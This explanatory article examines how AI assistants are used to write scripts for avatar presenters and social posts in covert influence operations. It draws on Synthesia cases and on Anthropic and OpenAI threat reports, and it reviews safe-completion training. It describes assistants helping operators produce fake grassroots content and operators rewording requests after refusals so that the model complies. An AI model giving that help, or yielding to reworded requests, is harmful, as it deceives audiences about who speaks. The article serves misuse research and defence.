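# How AI assistants should handle requests for scripted presenters and spokespeople

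## Presenter scripts and the two uses they can serve

A presenter script is a text for a person, an actor or an AI-generated figure to speak to an audience. Companies use such scripts in staff training, internal news, product announcements and advertising, and an AI assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT can write one in seconds. Covert influence operations, which try to shape opinion while hiding who is behind them, who pays, or how many people are really speaking, need the same kind of text. A ministry that wants a newsreader or a neighbour to voice its views must supply a script, which can match, word for word, one that a company would order for its own staff. AI companies, video vendors and investigators disagree about how an assistant should respond when it cannot tell which use a script is for.

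### How a script reaches a face

Most of the legitimate demand is for routine business videos. Synthesia, a London company that sells AI video presenters, makes its money mainly from business training and internal communications, according to Garfinkle (2025), in *AI avatars are here in full force*. The drug maker Merck KGaA uses the presenters instead of live recordings for product updates. The software company ServiceNow said they halved production time on a set of 20 videos for new sales staff. The food company Mondelēz had produced 30,000 videos by late June 2025. Geoffrey Wright, who oversees the work there, had asked colleagues whether they would read an article he sent them if their job did not depend on it, and ninety-nine said no and one said maybe. By April 2026 over 90% of the Fortune 100 used Synthesia, according to Ciarallo (2026), in *Synthesia accelerates global expansion as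 enterprise contracts triple*. Ciarallo is Synthesia's head of US communications, and the figure may include companies where only one department uses the product, but even allowing for this, many people are ordering scripts for invented presenters.

The presenters are either stock or custom avatars. A stock avatar is a ready-made figure that any permitted customer can use. Garfinkle counted 250 of these in Synthesia's catalogue in 2025. A custom avatar belongs to one customer, who has it made from a real person's likeness or designed from scratch.

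A human presenter, either an actor or an employee, learns a script or reads it off a prompter. Synthesia's *Assistant* help page describes two ways to script an avatar. The customer can paste in a finished script, which the avatar speaks word for word, or upload a document and let the software draft the script. For drafting, the older version of the tool has optional fields for the objective, audience, language, tone and speaker's background. The last field is for a persona, an invented speaker with a name, a background and a manner, so inventing a presenter is an ordinary option in this business software.

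With newer integrations, users no longer have to paste the script into a video tool. HeyGen, a competitor, gives instructions for linking its service to Claude, which then writes the script, picks the avatar and has the video rendered. Synthesia offers a similar link inside ChatGPT. An assistant that only writes the script may never learn which avatar will speak it, and even one that picks the avatar through a video tool may not learn who will post the video or where.

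The assistant gets its information from two parties: the deploying business, which is the company or developer that builds a product on the model, and the end user, who types the request. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, calls the deploying business the "operator", while OpenAI calls it the "developer". The deploying business usually gives its instructions in a system prompt, a standing text that the assistant receives before the conversation and that the end user may not be able to see. A vendor of training videos might state there that its customers make onboarding courses. The two parties can also be the same person, and often there is no system prompt, so the assistant has only the request to go on.

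### The port script

Suppose an end user asks for a 60-second script in which a woman called Maya explains why a new port terminal is good for local families. The assistant's draft includes these lines:

> Hi, I'm Maya. If you live near the harbour, you've watched the cranes go up. The new terminal means apprenticeships for our young people, fewer lorries queuing on the coast road, and work that doesn't stop when the summer visitors go home. It's a big change, and I think it's a good one for our town.

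In one case, the port company plays a video of the script to new staff on their first morning. The company's logo is in the corner, Maya is a stock avatar, and everyone in the room knows who paid for the video and why.

In the other case, a sponsor wants the terminal approved but wants to hide its support. It posts the video under the name of Maya, a fictional mother of two from the harbour district. Over the following week it posts eleven variations, each under the name of another fictional resident.

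Maya says the same words in both videos. Even if every claim about lorries and apprenticeships is true, viewers of the second are wrong about who is speaking, since no such resident exists. They are also wrong about whom she speaks for and how many people hold the view, because one client looks like a dozen households. People sensibly give weight to a neighbour with nothing to gain, and more to a dozen of them, and the sponsor is paying for that weight. New staff hear "our town" as a company being folksy, while the neighbours hear it as a claim that Maya lives there.

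Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) draws much the same distinction. It defines influence operations as "efforts to manipulate the information environment", including public and political debate, with intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" what people perceive, believe or do, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". Origin, sponsorship and coordination correspond closely to who speaks, for whom, and how many speakers there are. The paper's example is a hundred accounts posing as ordinary citizens and pushing one political view over a week. The word "typically" makes the definition wider than covert influence as used here, because it leaves room for operations that conceal nothing. The definition also depends on the intent of the person ordering the text, which a reader cannot determine from a sixty-second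 script for Maya.

Anthropic's rule against lying does not settle how the assistant should handle these requests, because it applies only to Claude's own sincere assertions. Anthropic distinguishes these, in which the speaker vouches for a claim, from performative assertions, which both sides know do not directly express the speaker's own view. An assistant that writes a persuasive essay on request, or a part for Maya, is performing, and the user knows it. Anthropic treats whether Claude should help somebody else deceive a third party as a question about avoiding harm. In both port cases the assistant has been honest with the user, but the script could deceive viewers, who are not in the conversation.

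### Four kinds of speaker

Much depends, then, on whose mouth the words go into. Audiences have long accepted some arrangements of this sort and would resent others.

An obviously fictional character is the easiest to accept. A cartoon crane that teaches dock safety can have a name, a childhood and opinions about hard hats without misleading anyone. Viewers can be misled when the character looks so real that they miss the fiction, or when it has a sponsor they don't know about. Political campaigns have begun to try such characters. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on an AI influencer's cross-over with a British party's campaign, which an analyst at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group on extremism and disinformation, thought was probably the first he had seen. Unless the party's name is attached to such a character, viewers can mistake campaign advertising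 for a fan's support.

A disclosed brand presenter speaks openly for an organisation, and the audience can tell, or is told, that the presenter is artificial or an actor. Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It* describes an advertisement for freight brokers in which a man opens with "Hello, my name is Mr. Cruise. And I'm an avatar." Chat products work similarly. Anthropic lets a business run Claude as "Aria from TechCorp", provided Aria never claims to be human to someone who sincerely asks.

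An organisation can make this kind of disclosure and still keep its reporters anonymous. In 2024 the Colombia-based organisation Connectas created two AI newsreaders, El Pana and La Chama, to present the work of a dozen independent Venezuelan outlets while the government was arresting journalists. Its director told Reuters, in *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024), that colleagues still out reporting faced much more risk. Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* (2024) records that the avatars introduced themselves as AI-generated and told viewers that journalists had produced the content. Hiding a name does not by itself make a presenter deceptive, and here viewers still knew that the presenters were AI-generated and roughly where the news came from. A brand presenter becomes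 deceptive when its script claims an experience the presenter cannot have had ("I switched last year and never looked back") or when the video omits the organisation's name.

People were using ghostwriters long before AI. Chief executives, ministers and best men all read out words that somebody else wrote, and audiences accept this because the speaker adopts the words and has to answer for them afterwards. That justification fails if the named person never agreed to the text, or is paid to deliver someone else's text as independent testimony. Anthropic mentions ghost-written testimony that reached a live session of the UN Human Rights Council.

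The remaining case is the invented independent citizen or journalist. Novelists invent such people, and companies use them in role-plays for customer-service staff or as imaginary customers in internal marketing plans. But presenting one to the public as real is deceptive whatever the figure says, because the message gets its force from an independence that is false. In early 2023 a video circulated in which "Alicia", a self-described pan-Africanist with an American accent, appealed for support for the military authorities in Burkina Faso. Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023) reports that Synthesia banned the account behind the Burkina Faso videos without disclosing whose it was. Maya of the harbour district is the same kind of invented citizen, used for a smaller subject.

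A presenter's face reveals little about which of these arrangements is being used. Mr. Cruise, the candid avatar in the freight advertisement, was also used to read the news.

### Wolf News

Graphika, a company that maps online networks, had exposed the pro-Chinese political spam operation Spamouflage several times since 2019. In late 2022 it found two videos of a new type among the operation's output. Both had news anchors, a man and a woman, and carried the logo of Wolf News, an outlet that probably did not exist. Each ran between one and a half and three minutes. One attacked the US government over gun violence, and the other stressed how much the world's economic recovery depended on cooperation between China and the United States.

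Graphika's analysts first took the anchors for paid actors because they looked like real people and because, in 2021, the firm had analysed an unconnected operation in Pakistan that hired commercial script readers to narrate fake news reports. Reverse image searches then found the same two faces in marketing videos in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish that had nothing to do with China. The woman was promoting a consulting company based in India. The man was Mr. Cruise. These videos led the analysts to Synthesia's website, which listed the pair as stock avatars named "Anna" and "Jason". Graphika had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use video of fictitious people generated by AI.

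Wolf News was weak propaganda. Neither video passed 300 views, the English was full of mistakes, and fake accounts shared the videos. Some of these weaknesses would be easier to fix today. Anyone with an AI assistant can now produce grammatical English, and Comms With AI's *AI avatar video for comms teams*, a hands-on test of three current tools, concluded that AI presenters now look real at a passing glance. Wolf News would still have needed a way to attract viewers.

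The videos were also hard to object to, which matters more for the question of scripts. Synthesia said at the time that it screened all content before release and allowed nothing political, but the videos got out anyway. After seeing one of them, its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, said they broke the company's terms, but Semafor reports that he also said "it's very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation". He had a point, because any trade minister could call for two large economies to cooperate. The outlet, the anchors and the accounts that shared the videos were fake, but someone reading only the script about cooperation could not have known that.

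### The Venezuelan videos

A few months later, a much more successful production used the same catalogue. According to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023), two advertisements from a channel called House of News began appearing all over YouTube in February 2023. The channel's English-speaking anchors were the stock avatars Noah and Daren. "How true is it that Venezuela is such a poor country?" one of them asked. As evidence, the advertisements cited crowded beaches at Carnival and a baseball tournament that had supposedly taken in $10 million from tickets and $7 million from food.

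The videos drew hundreds of thousands of views on YouTube, spread on TikTok, where they also ran as paid advertising, and then appeared on the state broadcaster VTV, according to El País' *They're not TV anchors, they're avatars* (2023). A VTV presenter told viewers that people in the United States and much of Latin America were talking about the baseball figures, although no official figures existed, according to the AFP report in Buenos Aires Times' *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023). VTV was presenting a government-friendly claim made by an invented foreigner as foreign opinion.

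The videos' slant is clearer than who ordered them. The Venezuelan fact-checking group Cazadores de Fake News analyzed them and called them state-sponsored. President Nicolás Maduro took offence and replied that this was "popular intelligence", not artificial intelligence. Synthesia reported the channel to YouTube, which removed it, and Garfinkle adds that Synthesia banned the customer. The writing explains little of the contrast with Wolf News, since both operations gave rented newsreaders mild, plausible scripts. House of News also had an advertising budget and a national television station.

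The videos also harmed Dan Dewhirst, a British actor with a small role in *Prometheus*, who had no part in making them. He had sold Synthesia his likeness during the pandemic, when acting work was scarce. The contract worried him enough to consult his agent, his union and lawyers, and the company assured him that nobody would use his avatar for anything illegal or unsavoury, according to Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda*. After somebody sent him the clip, he said, "I'm literally the face of fake news." International Business Times' *Actor Sells Likeness To AI Firm* reports that the avatar spoke with an American accent, in a voice that wasn't his.

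Dewhirst later told the Guardian that he may have lost clients and that the episode was "really, really damaging" to his mental health. Mark Torres, a creative director whose likeness appeared in a clip promoting military rule, feared that people would think he was involved in the coup. Both men had agreed to let their likenesses be used with scripts they would never read. Synthesia said it explains its terms and safeguards to actors before they sign, but conceded that its systems "may not be perfect". In October 2024 it restricted political content to enterprise customers with custom avatars.

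## What influence operations have asked assistants to write

Synthesia had finished scripts to judge when it screened the Wolf News videos. An AI assistant is involved earlier, while users are still explaining what they want, and they sometimes reveal what the script is for. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on influence operations whose users they have banned, and these reports are the best public record of what such operators ask for.

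The record needs careful reading because the companies mostly paraphrase the prompts and compress months of activity into a page or two, whereas the assistant received one message at a time. Even a request to shorten a headline looks sinister once an investigator knows that the user runs a fake newspaper. A fairer test is whether someone who saw only that message and the conversation before it would have thought it ordinary business.

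### Requests that gave the concealment away

Some operators told the assistant what they were doing. Anthropic found that, in Kenya, a single user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look like spontaneous grassroots comment, not a coordinated campaign. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others said that the opposition coalition was breaking up ahead of the 2027 election. The user supplied the talking points and hashtags, and often the draft tweets as well, so Claude mainly added volume and made the tweets sound human.

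Fifty posts would not have been odd in themselves, since an agency that runs a shop's account may draft two months of posts in an afternoon. But the instruction about spontaneity was suspicious, because a business that posts under its own name has no reason to hide that it planned its publicity. Claude had enough evidence to decline, and Anthropic mentions no refusal in its account of the case. That makes it a fairly clear case of wrongful help, in which an assistant fulfils a request that serves covert influence despite evidence that should have stopped it.

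OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025) describes a more gradual approach by Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators first had ChatGPT analyse social media posts about President Bongbong Marcos and suggest themes for replies, as any press office might. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long, in English and in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. The comments praised Marcos or criticised the vice-president, Sara Duterte. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted them under videos from five channels the operation ran, and other comments appeared on Facebook under mainstream news reports.

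The operators stated in their prompts that the Facebook work was meant to inundate the comment sections, which rules out most innocent explanations. Without that stated aim, even the second request could have seemed legitimate, since a party might give its volunteers a few sample comments. The operators also had ChatGPT write their sales pitches, which stated that the operation had created the five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda.

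The campaign OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon" is harder to sort, because the same users made requests of both kinds. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces it to what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The team wrote its prompts in Chinese and asked for short English comments and pictures with the message that data centres push up household electricity bills. For one request, it used a genuine report in a regional newspaper as the basis for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, which sets what power stations earn for being available. A consumer group could have sent that request, since plenty of Americans also believe data centres raise their bills.

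But the speakers were not real, and the operators were posing as Americans from various backgrounds. In a related effort, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, and wrote to a YouTuber hoping to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's failings. They also asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, one of which discussed "daily life personas", backup accounts and ways to stop Facebook from noticing coordination. The purpose of the comic strips was clear from that report, but not from the request for the strips alone.

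Users in a second Chinese campaign in the same document stated their purpose more openly. One called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform, and asked for content that would benefit China. The users also asked for cartoons about trade that showed President Trump but left out Xi Jinping and any imagery of China. On its own, that request could have come from any cartoonist who wanted to draw Trump.

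The avatars most like Maya in these cases came from a network that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition movement in exile. The network used AI to create them to accompany articles promoting the ten-point plan of Maryam Rajavi, who leads the MEK's political front. The operators gave the avatars Persian voices, styled them to look like average Iranians and deliberately hid that they were artificial. The Venezuelan newsreaders El Pana and La Chama, by contrast, told viewers that they were artificial.

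A Persian script explaining a politician's programme is normal work for a movement that, like this one, has its own television and radio outlets. The operators' standing instructions to a shared AI agent revealed the deception. The agent's memory files, notes that carry over from one session to the next, listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. The network's first Instagram posts left out the movement's name so that they would pass as neutral news. One user also had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, told it in Persian that it was now that man, and used it to hold live conversations with his contacts. People often ask an assistant to play a character, but they don't usually use it to impersonate a real person to his friends.

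Anthropic traced another operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates, who have a stake in the war in Sudan. Its operator had Claude write testimony for two named people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as independent witnesses, on condition that neither speech mentioned the UAE. The operator had also loaded a file into hundreds of sessions that described the mission as "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". That file set the request apart from ordinary speechwriting, where a country may be left out for many reasons. Anthropic's overview describes the testimony as delivered in a live session, but its fuller account of the case does not confirm that any of it reached its audience.

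### Requests that looked like office work

Much of what these operators asked for looked like ordinary office work. The closest match to the port script comes from "Stop News", a Russian operation that appears to be run by a marketing company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes its routine. An operator would paste a long Russian text into ChatGPT and ask for a script for a short news-style video, then a French translation, then hashtags and a search-optimized description. Some of the scripts went to YouTube and TikTok channels where an AI-generated newsreader, made with another tool, praised Russia's role in Africa. For the most elaborate videos, the operators split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a video-generator prompt for each.

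A company with staff in Dakar and Lyon might follow the same steps for its monthly update. An assistant could see that the Stop News texts took Russia's side, but it could not tell who would read them out or under what name. A reader of the Wolf News script could not have told either. OpenAI uses the term "gray zone" for prompts that may be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating a text or creating a website, and says a meaningful share of threat activity falls in this zone.

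A Chinese operation described in the same document asked for ideas and then a transcript for a TikTok post with the hashtag #MyImmigrantStory, along with suitable music and pictures. A real immigrant who felt shy about writing could ask for the same help.

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, had Claude write and rewrite articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic describes the prompts as highly standardised. The agency asked for a fixed data format, web-page code, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, as an agency would when ordering copy for any website. Comparing the articles exposed the operation, because the agency rewrote the same news story in opposite political directions for different audiences and added political angles to stories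 that had none. A single rewrite would have looked like the slanted articles that honest newspapers also print. The agency could request the text without mentioning the invented reporters who signed the articles or the 250 or more fake accounts that commented on them.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user ran the daily output of a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. The user asked Claude for job descriptions, employment contracts, a scoring system for staff articles and a three-strike dismissal procedure, and then asked which employees to keep. Managers ask for help with all of these. However, the contracts required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", which is unusual for a local station. This clause indicates who was in charge, but it does not by itself show that anyone was deceiving listeners, because a state broadcaster could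 impose similar terms openly.

One user had Claude draft statements for spokespeople at the Russian House, a cultural centre that openly represents Russia. The same user told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into news stories, and to remove formatting typical of AI writing so that the stories would pass for a local journalist's. Only the requests for news stories were deceptive, though the requests for statements were no less political.

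Invented experts are just as hard to spot. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user, probably in Russia, who ordered long commentaries on African politics. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists. The user asked for text without em-dashes and in the style of a human journalist. Many honest writers now make the same request, if only because their readers look down on text that seems machine-made.

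A Russian group that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel, asked ChatGPT for social media posts drawing attention to the institute's articles, as a think tank's press officer might. It also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that the writers were Russian, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). People who write in a second language often ask assistants to make them sound native, and those requests differ by only a few words from a request to hide the author's country.

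Operators also used assistants for work that no audience would see. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that pitched articles to news outlets. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian users mostly had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that they requested fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, though a script of that sort could equally be for a radio play. The Iranian users wanted help with two jobs that freelancers also use assistants for, writing long articles and writing pitches to editors, which they sent under the names of seven invented journalists.

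A request for an internal report is ordinary, but it can reveal more than any script because people describe their work frankly to their bosses. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a Chinese operation posed as two media outlets and a consultancy. Its users asked for social media posts and biographies, which any new small firm needs, but they also described the three entities as fronts for collecting intelligence. Without that description, the biographies would have looked harmless.

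### One template for shops and ministers

Several covert operators were marketing businesses with other customers, and they asked for commercial text as well as political text. The Kenyan user, trading as "Elkins Marketer", applied the same template, word for word, to retail brands. One job turned a promotional message into a series of organic-looking tweets, with a link in every fifth. Comm&Sense also requested some commercial marketing. OpenAI reports that the people behind Stop News requested promotional material for what looked like a range of Russian companies, including advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

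This mixture of commercial and political work makes the user's occupation a poor guide. An assistant that took the Kenyan or the Philippine user for a marketer would have been right, but it would not have learned about the political work. The retail jobs also deceive people. Shoppers who read a run of supposedly spontaneous tweets about a supermarket are mistaken about who is talking to them, just as voters are when the tweets concern a minister. Political requests deserve more worry because the voters' mistake matters more, but hiding the speaker is dishonest in both cases.

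Some paid campaigns fit neither heading. A user in Pakistan, connected to a for-hire business, worked on one that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The campaign posted on Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, and it attacked the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage. OpenAI found that the user had asked ChatGPT to help carry out a set of instructions, including one that each fake account should post 20 times a day. A filter for elections and party politics might have missed the whole campaign, although that instruction was a clear sign of deception.

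### What users did after a refusal

The requests that the models refused usually threatened a particular person. Claude would not help the Central African operation name real people as militants, which the user hoped would make security forces target them. The user turned to anonymous sources instead. BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company, was selling an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, and Anthropic reports that Claude refused several of its operator's requests in whole or in part. After Claude identified one dossier as material for political defamation, the operator negotiated more presentable wording and kept building. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying for the Data Center Bandwagon users.

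The best-documented case of what happened after a refusal involves Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit her, partly through fake accounts and complaints from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report, from which OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators then found posts using a hashtag mentioned in the report.

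Refusals over invented speakers are rarer. Claude declined to generate fake personas on a large scale for a Chinese surveillance operation, and in the Malaysian case it balked at language that openly evoked a psychological operation. But Anthropic records no refusal of the Kenyan tweets, the French agency's articles or the average Iranians. The likely reason is that Claude can see a threat to a named person in the requested text but can't tell from the text that a neighbour is invented.

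Milder interventions did not work well either. When Claude pointed out that the radio station's system for scoring staff rewarded political loyalty, the user relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and kept the scores. In a case involving Russian state media, the model marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

The evidence that refusing is futile is weak. The campaign against Takaichi did not get ChatGPT's advice, and an operator who gave up at the first refusal would probably never appear in a threat report. The cases support a narrower worry, that a user who learns which words led to a refusal can ask again without them, so the second request may reveal less than the first. An assistant that judged only the reworded request would ignore the first one, which is its best evidence.

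### Which cases become public

These cases are a biased sample for two reasons. First, Anthropic trains its systems to look for signals in how people plan campaigns and write material, so it is more likely to catch a user who demands fake spontaneity than one who asks politely for a script about a port. Outside tips started some investigations, including the Kenyan and Central African ones, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Second, operators can avoid both companies by running a downloadable model on their own machines. The user who wanted to discredit Takaichi described a wider effort that relied partly on such models.

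The second filter is the company's choice of what to publish. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and presents them as the most notable and novel threat activity it has found. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks in about 20 months, counting all types of abuse. It described its findings on users linked to the Chinese government as a limited snapshot, drawn from a selection of the activity it had stopped. The June 2026 document on data centres shows how a company's interests can affect the choice. OpenAI depends on data centres, one of the campaigns was also linked to accounts that attacked OpenAI by name, and hardly anyone engaged with the posts. None of this makes the findings wrong, but although outsiders can look up the posts, only the company can see the requests behind them.

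The two filters matter most to anyone who wants to turn the cases into rules. Threat reports show that covert operators ask for comments in bulk, but not how often honest marketers do the same, because the reports don't cover them. Without the figure for honest marketers, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a signal appears in covert requests than in legitimate ones. Even the figure for covert operators is unreliable, because careless operators are over-represented among those caught.

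### Six signals and their innocent explanations

The cases still provide a useful list of contextual signals, meaning anything beyond the requested text that makes covert use more or less likely. Even the harmless version of the port script arguably has two, since Maya is an invented local and a new terminal can be a political question. If the user then asks for eleven more residents and wants nothing to connect them with the sponsor, the request has at least four.

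Counting signals can also mislead, because they tend to appear together in innocent requests too. A consultant preparing the port company for a public meeting might want a dozen imaginary residents, with natural speech and strong opinions, to rehearse against. Either that project or a novel about a harbour town would explain nearly everything in the table below.

| Signal | Where it appeared | Innocent explanation |
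|---|---|---|
| Hidden sponsorship | UN testimony that had to leave out the UAE; first posts that left out the MEK's name | A client is keeping a product secret until launch, or a ghostwriter has signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Many supposedly independent voices | Data-centre comments from "Americans" of varied backgrounds; Comm&Sense's comments for dozens of accounts | A firm is trying out a message on imaginary customers |
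| Invented local identity | Avatars styled as average Iranians; Chinese operators posing as immigrants in the United States | A training film needs a resident for an actor to play |
| Orders to seem spontaneous | The Kenyan tweets | A nervous presenter wants a script that doesn't sound read out |
| Bulk quantities | Batches of 50 tweets in Kenya; thousands of articles from the French agency | An agency is filling a posting calendar or testing versions of an advertisement |
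| Political subject | Stop News scripts about Russia in Africa; Kenyan posts about electricity prices | Parties, charities, companies and ordinary citizens argue about politics under their own names |

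## The view that the script itself should decide

Each signal in the table above has an innocent explanation, which a user with something to hide can also give. A consultant can say that the dozen residents are for a rehearsal, but a sponsor who plans to put them online can say the same. An assistant can't check either claim, but it can read the script it writes. Some researchers therefore want the assistant's answer to depend on the script rather than on a guess about the user.

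People who hold this view have good evidence that stated reasons are a poor guide. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, gave three leading models two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download what they found and clear the logs. Only the opening words differed, but all three models refused one request and complied with the other. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in OpenAI's o3 model. It refused when a user asked how to "light a pyrogen at a distance" (a pyrogen is a material used in fireworks), but answered in full when asked for the same electrical specifications in drier language.

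If users can get around a rule this way, it mostly stops people who are honest or who word their requests badly. Judging the script also treats users equally, because nobody has to reveal their employer or political opinions to get help.

### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI adopted much of this view for GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse. GPT-5's safe-completion training instead teaches the model to help as much as it can while keeping its output safe. This suits dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

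The training has two stages. In the first, the researchers attach OpenAI's written policy on a subject to each practice prompt and have a reasoning model consult it before answering. The model can answer directly, give limited help without operational detail, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives. Another model, which also has the policy, removes unsafe answers. The researchers then train the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leave the policy out of the prompt, so the model has to learn the policy instead of looking it up.

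In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. One grader scores safety, *s*, from 0 to 1, and another scores helpfulness, *h*, on the same range. The reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. The two scores are multiplied, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.1, while a limited answer that scores 0.6 and 1 gets 0.6. If the researchers added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would still get 0.9. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a suitable alternative, so a refusal that includes such help gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Minor violations lower the safety score without reducing it to 0.

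The reward favours a port script without an invented resident only if the policy counts invented residents as unsafe. Otherwise, the script with the most persuasive fake neighbour gets a full safety score and a higher helpfulness score.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Intent still counts, because the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow if the user clearly states a harmful aim. Both graders also read the user's prompt along with the answer. The method therefore doesn't judge the output alone, which is sensible because an assistant shouldn't ignore a user who plainly admits to a harmful aim.

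### The comparison with refusal training

In a controlled test, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the other training data the same. They also compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways.

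The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, judged whether each answer was safe, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion version in the controlled pair was safer and slightly more helpful than the other. GPT-5 Thinking scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and 10 points higher for malicious ones. Its mistakes were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

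Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. The product pair showed a similar pattern, with 90% of answers rated safe against 85%.

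In the controlled pair, which is the better evidence for the training method, the human ratings showed a small gain in safety. The gain in helpfulness was larger. Some of the helpfulness gain in the automated scores comes from the scale, which favors a useful alternative (3) over a bare refusal (1), much as the training does. But the human reviewers also preferred the new answers, so the scale can't explain all of the gain.

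It is much less certain how far the results apply to presenter scripts. Two-thirds of the prompts, including most of the dual-use ones, concerned illegal activity. Less than 10% fell into the category that covered attempts at harmful political influence, along with personal data leaks and defamation, and Yuan and colleagues give no separate result for influence. A model can't make a script for Maya safer by leaving out quantities, as it can with an answer about explosives, because the script contains none.

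### What later tests found

Later test results have been less favorable. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use prompt. When models answered dual-use prompts only in general terms, 58% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When models first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that task, 19% were unsafe.

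That result is relevant to Maya's case. Even if a cautious assistant left out the figures and softened the praise for the terminal, the script would still be an endorsement from an invented neighbour. A specific script for an identified company presenter would be closer to the approach that did well.

In the tests, small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. On average, models answered all five wordings of a dual-use prompt safely in only 53% of sets. In 21% every answer was unsafe, and in the remaining quarter the result depended on the wording. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score for help within safe limits. Yet when Uppaal and colleagues again showed it the prompts it had answered unsafely, it often correctly identified them as requiring limits or a refusal.

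These figures should be read with some caution because one AI model generated the prompts and another graded the answers. On dual-use prompts, the grader's harm ratings differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale, while the humans differed from one another by 0.56. The test covered fraud but had no category for political influence.

Other researchers have also found partial answers hard to produce reliably. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of models that handle both images and text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest average safe-completion rate, at only 7.9%, though newer models have since replaced that family. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the line between helping and refusing but tries to make refusals more informative. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) gives hand-picked examples of a small model that accepts the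 legitimate part of a request, declines the risky part and offers an alternative. The model had also learned to end with a hope that its answer helps, and did so in 20% of its safe replies to people trying to trick it.

OpenAI has partly moved away from judging one answer at a time. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier messages and, in rare cases, short notes from earlier conversations. In long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The work does not yet cover other subjects.

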